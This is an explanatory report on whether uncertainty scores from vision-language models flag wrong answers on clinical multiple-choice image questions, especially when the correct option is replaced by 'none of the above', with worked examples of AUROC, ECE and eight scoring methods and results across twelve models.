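# Can uncertainty estimates from vision-language models anticipate failure when the correct answer is withheld?

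## What does it mean to withhold the correct answer, and how is a warning signal judged?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers often test VLMs with multiple-choice visual question answering, in which the model receives an image, a question about it and a short list of options, and has to pick one. A VLM could help diagnose disease from medical images or grade how far it has advanced, but it can also give a fluent and confident answer that is wrong. An uncertainty estimate is a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and users hope to use high values as a warning of errors.

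*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question about a photograph of the back of a patient's eye. The question is how severe the patient's diabetic retinopathy is, meaning the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. It offers four grades, and the paper does not give the correct one. For illustration, this report assumes that the correct grade is mild. The question then has three forms.

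| Form | Options | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A: no retinopathy; B: mild nonproliferative; C: advanced proliferative; D: very severe nonproliferative | B, the mild grade |
| Added-option test | The same four, and E: none of the options is correct | B, the mild grade |
| Withheld-answer test | A: no retinopathy; B: none of the options is correct; C: advanced proliferative; D: very severe nonproliferative | B, none of the options |

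The new choice is "none of the above" (NOTA). Fazla and colleagues call the test that adds this option +nota, and the test that also withholds the correct answer -correct+nota.

In the added-option test, the NOTA option is only a distraction. The image has not changed and the mild grade is still on the list, so a good model keeps its answer and its uncertainty should change little. In the harder withheld-answer test, no listed grade fits the image, so a good model chooses the NOTA option. A weaker model may pick a wrong grade, but it can still be safe to use if its uncertainty is clearly higher than when the correct grade was listed, because the user can then catch the error. The dangerous case is a wrong grade with uncertainty as low as it was for the right one.

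*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test of this kind, built from MMBench, a general benchmark for VLMs. The researchers removed the correct option from each question, dropped questions with only two options because one would have been left, and took out by hand those that had become ambiguous. This left 820 questions. Their basic setting has no NOTA option, so the model has to object on its own. They accept "none of the above", a refusal, or an answer close to the missing option as correct. They also score questions in pairs, and a model succeeds only if it answers the standard question correctly and withholds an answer from the altered one. Without the pairing, a model that refused every question would get full marks on the altered half.

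The retinopathy question asks for the option that "most accurately reflects" the severity, which someone could read as a request for the nearest grade on offer, even when the exact grade is missing. The NOTA option is still strictly correct. But picking a neighbouring grade is a milder mistake than reporting advanced disease in a healthy eye, and the test scores both as errors.

### Why multiple choice, and what it assumes

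The clinical questions come from *GMAI-MMBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark assembled from 284 medical image datasets. The builders used each image's existing label as the correct answer and drew the wrong options at random from a pool. For questions about a whole image, the pool holds only the other categories of the same dataset. This is meant to exclude options that might also be correct. For example, a dataset about severe short-sightedness may contain eyes that also have diabetic retinopathy, so retinopathy might be a correct answer even if it were listed as a wrong option. The precaution matters for the withheld-answer test because the NOTA option is correct only if every remaining option is wrong. Fazla and colleagues took 210 questions for each of eight kinds of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and photographs of the retina. This gave 1,680 questions, each with two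 to five options.

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with the label, so no person or second model has to decide whether a free-text answer means the same as the reference. This helps when studying uncertainty estimates, because a judge's mistakes would otherwise be mixed with the estimate's own failures.

The format also assumes that a correct option is always on the list. But in clinical practice, a question may be ambiguous or badly posed, or the true diagnosis may be one that nobody wrote down. The benchmark doesn't always meet the assumption either. Fazla and colleagues reviewed the responses from which they could extract no answer, and found that some questions did not match their options or their image, and some were unanswerable because the image quality was poor. They did not have clinicians check their 1,680 questions.

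Another weakness of the format is that the options give information away. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found that on several benchmarks VLMs could pick the correct answer from the image and the options alone, without the question. They trace this to the wrong options, which tend to resemble the image less than the correct one does. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark for VLMs and measures how much such shortcuts contribute by running models with either the question or the image removed. A model that relied on matching options to the image would be likely to fail the withheld-answer test, where the best match is gone and the second best is wrong. However, the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues name are general ones, so how much of this applies to clinical images is an open question.

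### Abstention, and two different hopes

The usual way to act on an uncertainty estimate is abstention, where the system declines to answer or passes the case to a person when uncertainty is high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the example of automated health care, where control should pass to a human doctor when the network's confidence is low. The user sets an uncertainty threshold, and the system accepts answers below it and sends the rest to review.

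A small invented example shows how this works, and it will also serve for the measures further on. A model gives five answers:

| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Without any threshold, 60% of the answers are right. With a threshold of 0.7, one answer goes to review and three of the other four are right (75%). A stricter threshold of 0.5 sends two answers to review, one of them needlessly, and accuracy among the other three falls to 67%. At 0.25, only two answers go through, both right, and a person must review the other three. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary review, which can't be determined from the score.

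Now suppose we remove the correct option from all five questions, the model picks a wrong option each time, and its uncertainties stay the same. The threshold of 0.5 still lets three answers through, all of them wrong. A threshold chosen on ordinary questions protects against this failure only if removing the correct option raises the model's uncertainty.

Fazla and colleagues hypothesize (H1) that average uncertainty rises as accuracy falls in both tests, including the one that removes the correct option. Their other hypothesis (H2) is that answers with high baseline uncertainty, meaning uncertainty on the original question before any change to its options, are more likely to change. The failure that matters most here is a flip, a change from a correct answer on the original question to a wrong one on the changed question. In the withheld-answer test, a model that was originally correct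 cannot repeat its answer because that option is gone. It must choose the NOTA option to stay correct, and choosing another grade is a flip.

Baseline uncertainty can predict which answers will flip even if uncertainty doesn't rise when the correct option is withheld. Suppose a model answers four questions correctly, with baseline uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. When the correct options are withheld, the four scores stay the same, but the answers at 0.5 and 0.6 flip. Sorting the answers by baseline uncertainty would have put both flips at the top of the list. The opposite can also happen. If all four scores start at 0.2 and rise to 0.7 once the correct option is gone, the rise is a clear warning, but the baseline scores can't show which answers will flip because they are identical.

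The two also differ in when they can be used. A rise in uncertainty would help during use, such as when a doctor is looking at a list that lacks the right diagnosis. This doctor could not use baseline uncertainty, because measuring it requires the complete original question. Baseline uncertainty could instead flag correct but fragile answers, either while developers are testing a model or before those answers reach a user.

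### Ranking: AUROC

Discrimination is how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of wrong answers that the threshold catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The area has a simpler reading. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

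$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

The example has two wrong answers (0.3 and 0.8) and three right ones (0.1, 0.2 and 0.6), which makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A score with no information has an AUROC of 50%.

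AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every uncertainty by ten or adding the same amount to each would leave it unchanged. It therefore cannot show by itself whether uncertainty has risen after a change to the options. It also requires both correct and incorrect answers. If the model gets all five questions wrong, there are no pairs to compare and AUROC is undefined.

### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

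Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Guo and colleagues explain it with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8: in a well-calibrated model, 80 of them should be right. Their paper made expected calibration error (ECE) popular for modern neural networks, as *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration in deep learning, recounts. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

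$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is group $m$ out of $M$. Lower is better.

If confidence is one minus uncertainty, the five answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If all five are in one group, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero, even though one wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. With the ten equal groups that Fazla and colleagues use, each answer falls in its own group, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and ECE is 0.36. The same answers can therefore look perfectly or badly calibrated depending on the grouping, though the effect is extreme here because there are only five. With 1,680 answers, the groups hold 168 on average, but over- and underconfident answers can still cancel out inside a group.

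The Brier score avoids groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For the example, this gives (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.188, where lower is again better. One wrong answer, with a confidence of 0.7, contributes more than half of the total.

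The same five answers could have two other sets of scores. One gives every answer an uncertainty of 0.4, and the other gives 0.01 to each right answer and 0.02 to each wrong one.

| Uncertainties | AUROC | Calibration gap (one group) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.01 if right, 0.02 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.386 | 0.384 |

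The constant score has no calibration gap but is useless for choosing which answers to review. The tiny scores rank the answers perfectly, and a threshold of 0.015 would catch every error, but a user who took the scores at face value would believe that all five answers were almost certainly right. The Brier score is affected by both faults, so it is a useful check on ECE, though it doesn't reliably show which fault is present.

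ECE and the Brier score require confidences between 0 and 1, but several kinds of uncertainty score have no natural upper limit. In the clinical study, Fazla and colleagues therefore ran each model on 1,000 separate questions, took the 99th percentile of its uncertainties as the top of the scale, and rescaled the scores for each pair of model and method. A rescaled confidence of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such answers are correct, so a poor ECE can come partly from the scaling. Rescaling largely leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the scores in the same order.

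### When flips are rare or common: AUPRC

AUROC can also measure how well uncertainty predicts flips. Among answers that were correct on the original question, it measures how often one that later flips had higher baseline uncertainty than one that stays correct. Because flips may be rare in one test and common in another, Fazla and colleagues also use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that flip, and recall is the share of flips that the threshold flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold loosens.

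Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, stress that a score with no skill always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUPRC equals the share of positive cases. With one positive for every ten negatives, that is 0.09. Every AUPRC must therefore be reported with its no-skill value. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model in the clinical study, this value is 0.251 in the added-option test and 0.600 in the withheld-answer test. An AUPRC of 0.65 would be strong in the added-option test but only slightly better than guessing in the withheld-answer test.

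## How is an uncertainty score obtained from a model?

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. An uncertainty score can use these probabilities, the differences between several answers to the same question, or both. Fazla and colleagues compare eight such scores. None requires retraining the model, which suits a hospital that buys its model from a vendor.

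Their prompt asks for a concise answer that begins with the letter of the chosen option in square brackets. In the retinopathy example, suppose the model answers with the letter B and two more tokens, and gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.99 and 0.98. (For simplicity, this ignores the brackets.)

### Token probabilities

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Three of the eight scores differ only in which tokens they use:

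$$\text{Label NLL} = -\ln p_{\text{label}} \qquad \text{Average NLL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln p_t \qquad \text{Maximum NLL} = \max_t\,(-\ln p_t)$$

Here $p_{\text{label}}$ is the probability of the chosen letter, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in a response of $L$ tokens.

The three tokens in the example have NLLs of 0.357 for the letter and 0.010 and 0.020 for the other two. Label NLL, which Fazla and colleagues introduce, is therefore 0.36. Maximum NLL is also 0.36, because the letter is the least certain token. Average NLL is only 0.13, because the two near-certain tokens lower the average.

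Longer answers dilute the letter's uncertainty more. If the model also writes out the full name of the grade, adding 19 tokens with probability 0.99 each, average NLL falls to 0.03, although the letter is as uncertain as before. Maximum NLL has a different weakness because it can reflect uncertainty about wording. The benchmark's full wording for this grade is "mild (or early)", and if the model splits its probability evenly between "mild" and "early", that token has an NLL of 0.69, which is higher than the letter's even though both words name the same grade.

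Label NLL avoids both problems, but it works best when the model gives its answer letter before any reasoning. If the model reasoned at length first, that reasoning would often nearly determine the letter, so the letter's probability would be close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

Letter probabilities also compare only the listed options with each other. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to B, 0.20 to C and 0.10 to A. The NOTA option then replaces the correct grade at B, and the model gives NOTA almost no probability but keeps A and C in the same proportion. C now has a probability of 0.67. Label NLL rises only from 0.36 to 0.41, but the answer is now wrong.

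### Repeated answers

Sample consistency and semantic entropy ignore the probabilities and look at how often the model changes its answer. The program asks the same question $N$ times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many responses, $n_y$, choose each option $y$:

$$\text{Sample consistency} = 1 - \frac{\max_y n_y}{N} \qquad \text{Semantic entropy} = -\sum_y \frac{n_y}{N}\ln\frac{n_y}{N}$$

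If ten responses choose B seven times, C twice and A once, sample consistency is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A higher sample consistency score means less agreement, despite the name. Semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten responses chose B, both scores would be 0.

Sample consistency depends only on how many votes the most common answer gets. If B gets seven of ten votes, the score is 0.3 whether the other three all go to C or are split evenly among three options. Semantic entropy is 0.61 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Neither score reflects how serious the disagreement is, so a split between mild and advanced disease counts the same as an equal split between two neighbouring grades.

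Semantic entropy was designed for free text, where a second model has to decide which responses mean the same thing. In multiple choice, responses can simply be grouped by the option they choose. A program still has to read that option from each response, and a mistake can create a false disagreement between responses or hide a real one. When a response did not give the letter in the requested format, Fazla and colleagues used a separate language model to identify the option. This happened in at most 4.8% of runs for any VLM, and a manual check of 130 cases found the identified option correct in 95%.

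The sampling settings matter more. Drawing directly from letter probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would produce the 7–2–1 split on average. Fazla and colleagues reduce the randomness with a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. The temperature raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns the three values into 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. Nucleus sampling then keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%, which removes A and leaves B with 89% of the draws.

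When only two letters have any real chance of being chosen, the model under these settings always selects the likelier one once its original probability exceeds about 0.79. Sample consistency would then be 0 whether that probability was 0.80 or 0.999, whereas Label NLL would be 0.22 at 0.80 and 0.001 at 0.999. Fazla and colleagues also put the options in up to four different orders, which may restore some variation. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related score on general images and found that it ranked errors best at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0. Sampling more responses also improved the ranking, but the gains largely levelled off at about 15 responses.

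### Distances between answers

Two further scores turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A separate model, the encoder, produces the embeddings. If $x_i$ is the embedding of response $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all $N$ embeddings (the centroid), the scores are:

$$\text{EigenEmbed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2 \qquad \text{Radial Dispersion Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert_1$$

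EigenEmbed is the average squared straight-line distance from the centroid. The Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) sums the absolute differences from the centroid in every coordinate. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) proposed RDS in *Distance Is All You Need* as a simple alternative to grouping answers by meaning, which they consider brittle. They also offer a version that weights responses by their probability, when the model provides it.

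Suppose, for example, that the encoder places every B response at (1, 0, 0), every C response at (0, 1, 0) and every A response at (0, 0, 1). The centroid of the 7–2–1 split is then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which gives an EigenEmbed of 0.46 and an RDS of 9.2. Because RDS is a sum, twenty responses in the same proportions would double it to 18.4, so RDS values are comparable only when the number of responses is the same.

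In principle, the distance between two answers can measure how much they differ, which counting votes cannot do. With real encoders, however, two responses that choose different grades may share nearly all their words and lie close together, while two wordings of the same grade may lie further apart. Huy and colleagues show that wording alone can inflate scores that average the distances between pairs of answers. Their argument also applies to EigenEmbed, because the mean squared distance from a centroid is half the mean squared distance between pairs.

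The encoder makes a large difference. With a general-purpose encoder, EigenEmbed was close to chance for eleven of the twelve models in the clinical study, with an AUROC between 47% and 53%. With a biomedical encoder, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 47% to 60%. Fazla and colleagues chose the biomedical encoder because it did better on their own dataset, which may slightly inflate the results for both embedding scores.

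### Probabilities of repeated answers

The last of the eight, PRO (short for "probability only"), uses both repeated answers and token probabilities. The probability of a whole response, $P(g_i)$, is the product of its token probabilities, or 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.68 in the example. PRO rescales the probabilities of the sampled responses so that they sum to 1, and takes the entropy of the result:

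$$p(g_i) = \frac{P(g_i)}{\sum_j P(g_j)} \qquad \text{PRO} = -\sum_i p(g_i)\ln p(g_i)$$

The formula only makes sense if identical responses count once. Otherwise ten identical responses would each get a share of 0.1, and perfect agreement would produce the highest possible score, ln 10. Fazla and colleagues report a minimum of 0 for every method, which fits this reading.

Suppose the ten responses contain three different texts, one for each letter, with probabilities of 0.68, 0.19 and 0.09. PRO is then 0.79, close to the semantic entropy. If the model instead words answer B in two ways, with probabilities of 0.34 each, PRO rises to 1.28 even though the probability of each letter is unchanged. Response length also affects PRO because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, so a short response can dominate a longer one that chooses the same option.

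Answer length can also make a score look better than it is. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scores separate poor or ambiguous inputs from clean ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone identified poor images with an AUROC of 87%, compared with 77% for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images and 3% of those about clean ones. The benchmark's questions called for free text, and a letter-first format leaves less room for this effect.

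### The same mistake ten times

The five scores that use repeated answers can't detect an error that the model makes every time, no matter how many samples are drawn. If the model gives the same wrong grade in the same words ten times, all five scores are zero, just as they would be for a right answer repeated ten times.

Huy and colleagues tested semantic entropy on ambiguous images for which Qwen2.5-VL had given wrong answers. They measured how definite the model's internal representation of each image was, then compared the fifth of images with the most definite representations to the fifth with the least definite. Every answer was wrong, so a good uncertainty score would have been high in both groups. Semantic entropy was high only in the least definite group. In the other group, the model kept repeating its mistake and semantic entropy stayed low.

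Token probabilities can show some uncertainty even when all ten responses agree, but a model may also give a wrong answer a probability near 1. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark that asks the same question about an image that fits common knowledge and about others that contradict it. They scored each answer by the entropy of the model's token probabilities, averaged over the answer. The AUROC of this score was 83% on the ordinary images and 48% on the contradictory ones for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 68% and 45% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models' confidence probably came from what is usually true rather than from the image.

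### Access and cost

| Score | What it needs | Responses | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label NLL | Probability of the letter | 1 | 0.36 |
| Average NLL | Probabilities of all output tokens | 1 | 0.13 |
| Maximum NLL | Probabilities of all output tokens | 1 | 0.36 |
| Sample consistency | Text | Several | 0.3 |
| Semantic entropy | Text | Several | 0.80 |
| EigenEmbed | Text and an encoder | Several | 0.46 |
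| RDS | Text and an encoder | Several | 9.2 |
| PRO | Text and token probabilities | Several | 0.79 |

Some companies don't release token probabilities, so with Google's Gemini models, Wang and colleagues could only use scores from repeated answers. Fazla and colleagues did obtain the probabilities for GPT-4.1-Mini, the only proprietary model in their study.

When the probabilities are available, computing the NLL scores takes almost no time beyond generating the answer. Scores based on repeated answers take much longer. Park and colleagues measured about 7 seconds per question for semantic entropy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.6 seconds for asking the model how confident it was. Nearly all of the 7 seconds is spent generating the answers. Huy and colleagues found that grouping the answers and computing semantic entropy took only about 0.3 seconds.

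To compare the methods fairly, Fazla and colleagues generated ten responses for every order of the options, even for scores that need only one response. This meant up to 40 runs per question, and the largest models took 20 to 23 hours on three H100 graphics processors. A hospital that used Label NLL alone could run the model just once per question.

### Asking the model, or returning several options

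The simplest alternative is verbalized confidence, where the user asks the model for its confidence, for example as a percentage. This works with any model that returns text. But the percentage is itself generated text, so it may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of "true" as the confidence. This requires token probabilities and one extra query. According to Fazla and colleagues, Xia and colleagues (2024) used a variant on medical questions, asking "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" and taking the probability of "yes".

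Conformal prediction returns a set of options, and a larger set means more uncertainty. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers and finds a cutoff that the probability of the correct option exceeds in, for example, 90% of them. For a new question, the set contains every option above the cutoff. If the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a cutoff of 0.15 gives a set of the first two. On average, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct option, as long as the new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the withheld-answer test if the developer set the cutoff on questions that all listed the correct answer.

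### Changing the image

Visual Semantic Entropy tries to expose repeated mistakes by changing the image slightly. Huy and colleagues add faint random noise to make ten copies of the image, ask the same question about each, and group the answers by meaning. Each group has a typical answer $p_k$ and a share of the answers $w_k$. The score is the average distance $d$ between the typical answers, weighted by the groups' shares:

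$$\text{VSE} = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

The score is 0.46 when the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the distance between any two groups is 1. Different wordings within a group don't raise the score. The method requires only the VLM's text output and a second model to compare meanings, and it takes about as much compute as semantic entropy.

The question stays the same because rewording it can change the answers more than altering the image does. When Huy and colleagues varied both, the answers grouped more by wording than by image in all four models. Adding noise raised the entropy of consistently wrong answers by only 0.08 to 0.16 on average, and one of the four increases was not statistically significant.

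It is also unclear how specifically the noise tests the relevant part of the image. On general images, Huy and colleagues got an AUROC of 79% when they added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 75% when they added it everywhere else. On a retina photograph, the same noise might hide tiny lesions that determine the grade, and a changed answer would then be weak evidence of uncertainty about the original image.

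VAUQ removes part of the image instead. It uses the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each generated token draws on each patch of the image. Park and colleagues mask the patches with the most attention and compare the entropy of the model's token probabilities before and after:

$$s = H_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}} - H_{\text{full}})$$

$H_{\text{full}}$ and $H_{\text{masked}}$ are the entropies with the full and the masked image, and $\alpha$ weights the comparison between them. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.4 with the full image, and $\alpha$ is 1. If masking raises the first answer's entropy to 1.2 and the second's only to 0.5, their scores are −0.4 and 0.3. The second answer hardly depended on the masked patches, so it counts as riskier under VAUQ.

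VAUQ took only 0.73 seconds per question on LLaVA-1.5-7B because the model does not have to generate extra answers, but the method needs access to the model's attention weights and token probabilities. In the separate test by Wang and colleagues, VAUQ separated uncertain inputs from clean ones on Qwen2.5-VL-7B only one or two percentage points better than the same entropy without masking.

Neither method checks whether the list of options is complete. In the withheld-answer test, a model may use the retinal image to choose the nearest listed grade. Its answer would then depend strongly on the image and might not change when a little noise is added, so both uncertainty scores could be low even though the answer is wrong.

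### Training a failure predictor

A developer can also train a second model to predict which answers are wrong. *ViLU*, by Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, does this for models such as CLIP, which don't generate text. These models convert an image and a list of candidate labels into embeddings and choose the label closest to the image. The usual uncertainty score is one minus the probability of that label. This score can be misleadingly low when two labels are similar, such as "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky".

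ViLU trains a small neural network to estimate the probability that the model's answer is wrong. The network receives the embedding of the image, the embedding of the chosen label, and a weighted mix of all the candidate labels, which lets it take close competitors into account. It learns from examples marked as correct or incorrect, with extra weight on errors when they are rare. In a batch with 80 correct answers and 20 errors, each error counts 1.6 times as much as a correct answer.

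ViLU needs the model's embeddings but not its internal weights. The main difficulty is getting labelled examples, which in medicine require expert diagnoses. Applying ViLU's approach to a VLM that generates text would require a different design. If every training question listed the correct answer, the training data would contain no examples of the failure that the withheld-answer test creates. Fazla and colleagues left out trained predictors and conformal methods because these need access to the model or considerably more setup.

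### From a score to a confidence

As a formula, the rescaling that Fazla and colleagues apply before computing ECE and the Brier score is:

$$c = 1 - \min\left(\frac{u}{U_{99}},\,1\right)$$

Here $u$ is the original uncertainty and $U_{99}$ is the 99th percentile of the uncertainty scores on the 1,000 separate questions. Any score above this limit gets a confidence of 0. Using the 99th percentile instead of the highest value prevents a few extreme scores from pushing all the others towards a confidence of 1.

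The limits in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on them:

| Score | Original value | Assumed limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label NLL | 0.36 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Sample consistency | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.38 |

All three rows describe the same situation, in which the letter had a probability of 0.70 and seven of ten responses agreed. Two of the scores convert naturally to 0.70, Label NLL by reversing the logarithm and sample consistency by subtracting it from one. The rescaling instead replaces both with numbers that depend on how uncertain the model was on other questions.

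It also makes the lowest confidence scores too low. When a model spreads its responses almost evenly over four options, its semantic entropy is about 1.37, above the assumed limit, so its confidence is 0. But a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so this alone creates a calibration gap of 25 percentage points for such answers.

The rescaling never uses the correct answers to the 1,000 questions. Methods such as temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, adjust a model's confidence to fit its accuracy on labelled questions as closely as possible. Fazla and colleagues instead chose a simple procedure that works the same way for all eight scores, and they describe the lack of a principled alternative as a gap in the field. The limit depends only on the model and the method, so comparing one method's ECE before and after a change to the options is safer than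 comparing two methods, which have different limits.

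## How do the methods compare across models and benchmarks?

Fazla and colleagues computed all eight scores for twelve VLMs on the same 1,680 clinical questions. Nine are general-purpose models that are free to download: four from the Qwen family, three from LLaVA and two from Molmo. Another is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. The last two, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B, specialise in medicine. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

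Each model answered every question up to 40 times. The researchers varied the order of the options because a model may favour options in certain positions. The model's answer was the option it chose most often, with ties broken at random.

Accuracy ranged from 33.9% for Molmo-7B to 47.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while random guessing would get 25% on a question with four options. Even the best model got more than half of the questions wrong, so a useful score has to distinguish the minority of answers that a doctor could rely on from the rest. The table below gives each score's average result and range across the twelve models, as percentages.

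| Score | Mean AUROC | Range | Mean ECE | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label NLL | 62.2 | 49.1–72.0 | 29.8 | 12.6–55.9 |
| Average NLL | 58.7 | 48.6–66.3 | 29.6 | 11.9–48.8 |
| Maximum NLL | 59.2 | 49.0–67.5 | 27.1 | 12.9–43.9 |
| Sample consistency | 59.2 | 50.8–65.7 | 37.0 | 26.9–59.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 59.3 | 50.8–65.8 | 35.2 | 25.0–59.2 |
| PRO | 58.8 | 48.1–66.6 | 22.0 | 12.5–44.9 |
| EigenEmbed | 57.7 | 51.6–63.2 | 28.9 | 20.0–52.2 |
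| RDS | 57.6 | 51.6–63.6 | 25.6 | 10.8–52.1 |

### Ranking errors on clinical images

Label NLL ranked errors best, or statistically tied for best, on 11 of the 12 models, although it needs only one response. The exception was Molmo-7B, where all three NLL scores were slightly worse than chance and semantic entropy reached 55.1%.

The highest AUROC in the study was 72.0%, for Label NLL on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The next best score on that model was 4.5 points lower. Even so, a doctor given pairs of one right and one wrong answer, who reviewed only the more uncertain answer in each pair, would miss the error in about 28% of pairs.

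Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which produced the top result, gave no usable answer in 7.9% of its runs, compared with at most 0.4% for ten of the other models. If those runs came mostly from hard questions, leaving them out would make the model look better than it is.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of score. The averages for the eight scores are within 5 points of each other, while Label NLL alone varies by 23 points between models.

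Sample consistency provided almost no information on MedGemma-4B, with an AUROC of 50.8%. Its ECE was 59.4% at an accuracy of 37.2%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%, which suggests that its repeated answers almost never differed. Label NLL still reached an AUROC of 57.8%, because the probability of an answer letter can vary even when repeated samples all give the same letter.

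### Calibration on clinical images

No score was the best calibrated on every model. PRO had the lowest ECE on five models, RDS and Maximum NLL on three each, and Average NLL on one. Label NLL usually ranks errors best, but it was among the worst calibrated scores on the two MedGemma models, with ECEs of 55.9% and 53.1%, so it can greatly overstate how often a model is right.

Fazla and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that scores based on repeated answers or embeddings rarely rank errors best but give better calibrated confidence. RDS has a fairly low ECE on average, but sample consistency and semantic entropy have the highest average ECE of all eight scores. Some of these differences may come from how the scores are rescaled to confidences, since each score has its own upper limit.

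GPT-4.1-Mini had a respectable AUROC of 64.2%, but its ECE was above 39% for every score. Its accuracy was 43%, so an ECE of 40% would be consistent with an average confidence of about 83%. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the high ECE comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. They didn't test this explanation, and other researchers can't either, because OpenAI hasn't released a version of the model from before that stage.

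For hospitals, the paper recommends Label NLL for setting a review threshold, and PRO or RDS for showing clinicians a confidence score. The first recommendation fits the results well, but the second is weaker because even PRO has a large average gap of 22 points between confidence and accuracy. With a gap that size, answers shown to a doctor as "80% confident" might be right only 58% of the time.

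### Larger models

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy | Best AUROC | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B, 32B, 72B | 42.2, 44.1, 47.0 | 63.6, 67.0, 72.0 | 16.9, 16.9, 19.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7B, 34B | 35.5, 39.0 | 62.1, 67.0 | 20.5, 18.6 |
| Molmo | 7B, 72B | 33.9, 35.2 | 55.1, 59.8 | 15.0, 10.8 |
| MedGemma | 4B, 27B | 37.2, 39.3 | 57.8, 56.2 | 43.9, 18.7 |

The larger model was more accurate in every family and usually ranked its errors better, except in MedGemma. With the larger model, calibration improved greatly in MedGemma and somewhat in Molmo and LLaVA, but got worse in Qwen.

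Fazla and colleagues describe ECE in Qwen as rising from 12.5% to 19.7%. The 12.5% is for Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier-generation model, so this comparison mixes size with other changes. Within Qwen2.5-VL, ECE rises only from 16.9% to 19.7%. None of these trends is firm, because each family has only two or three models.

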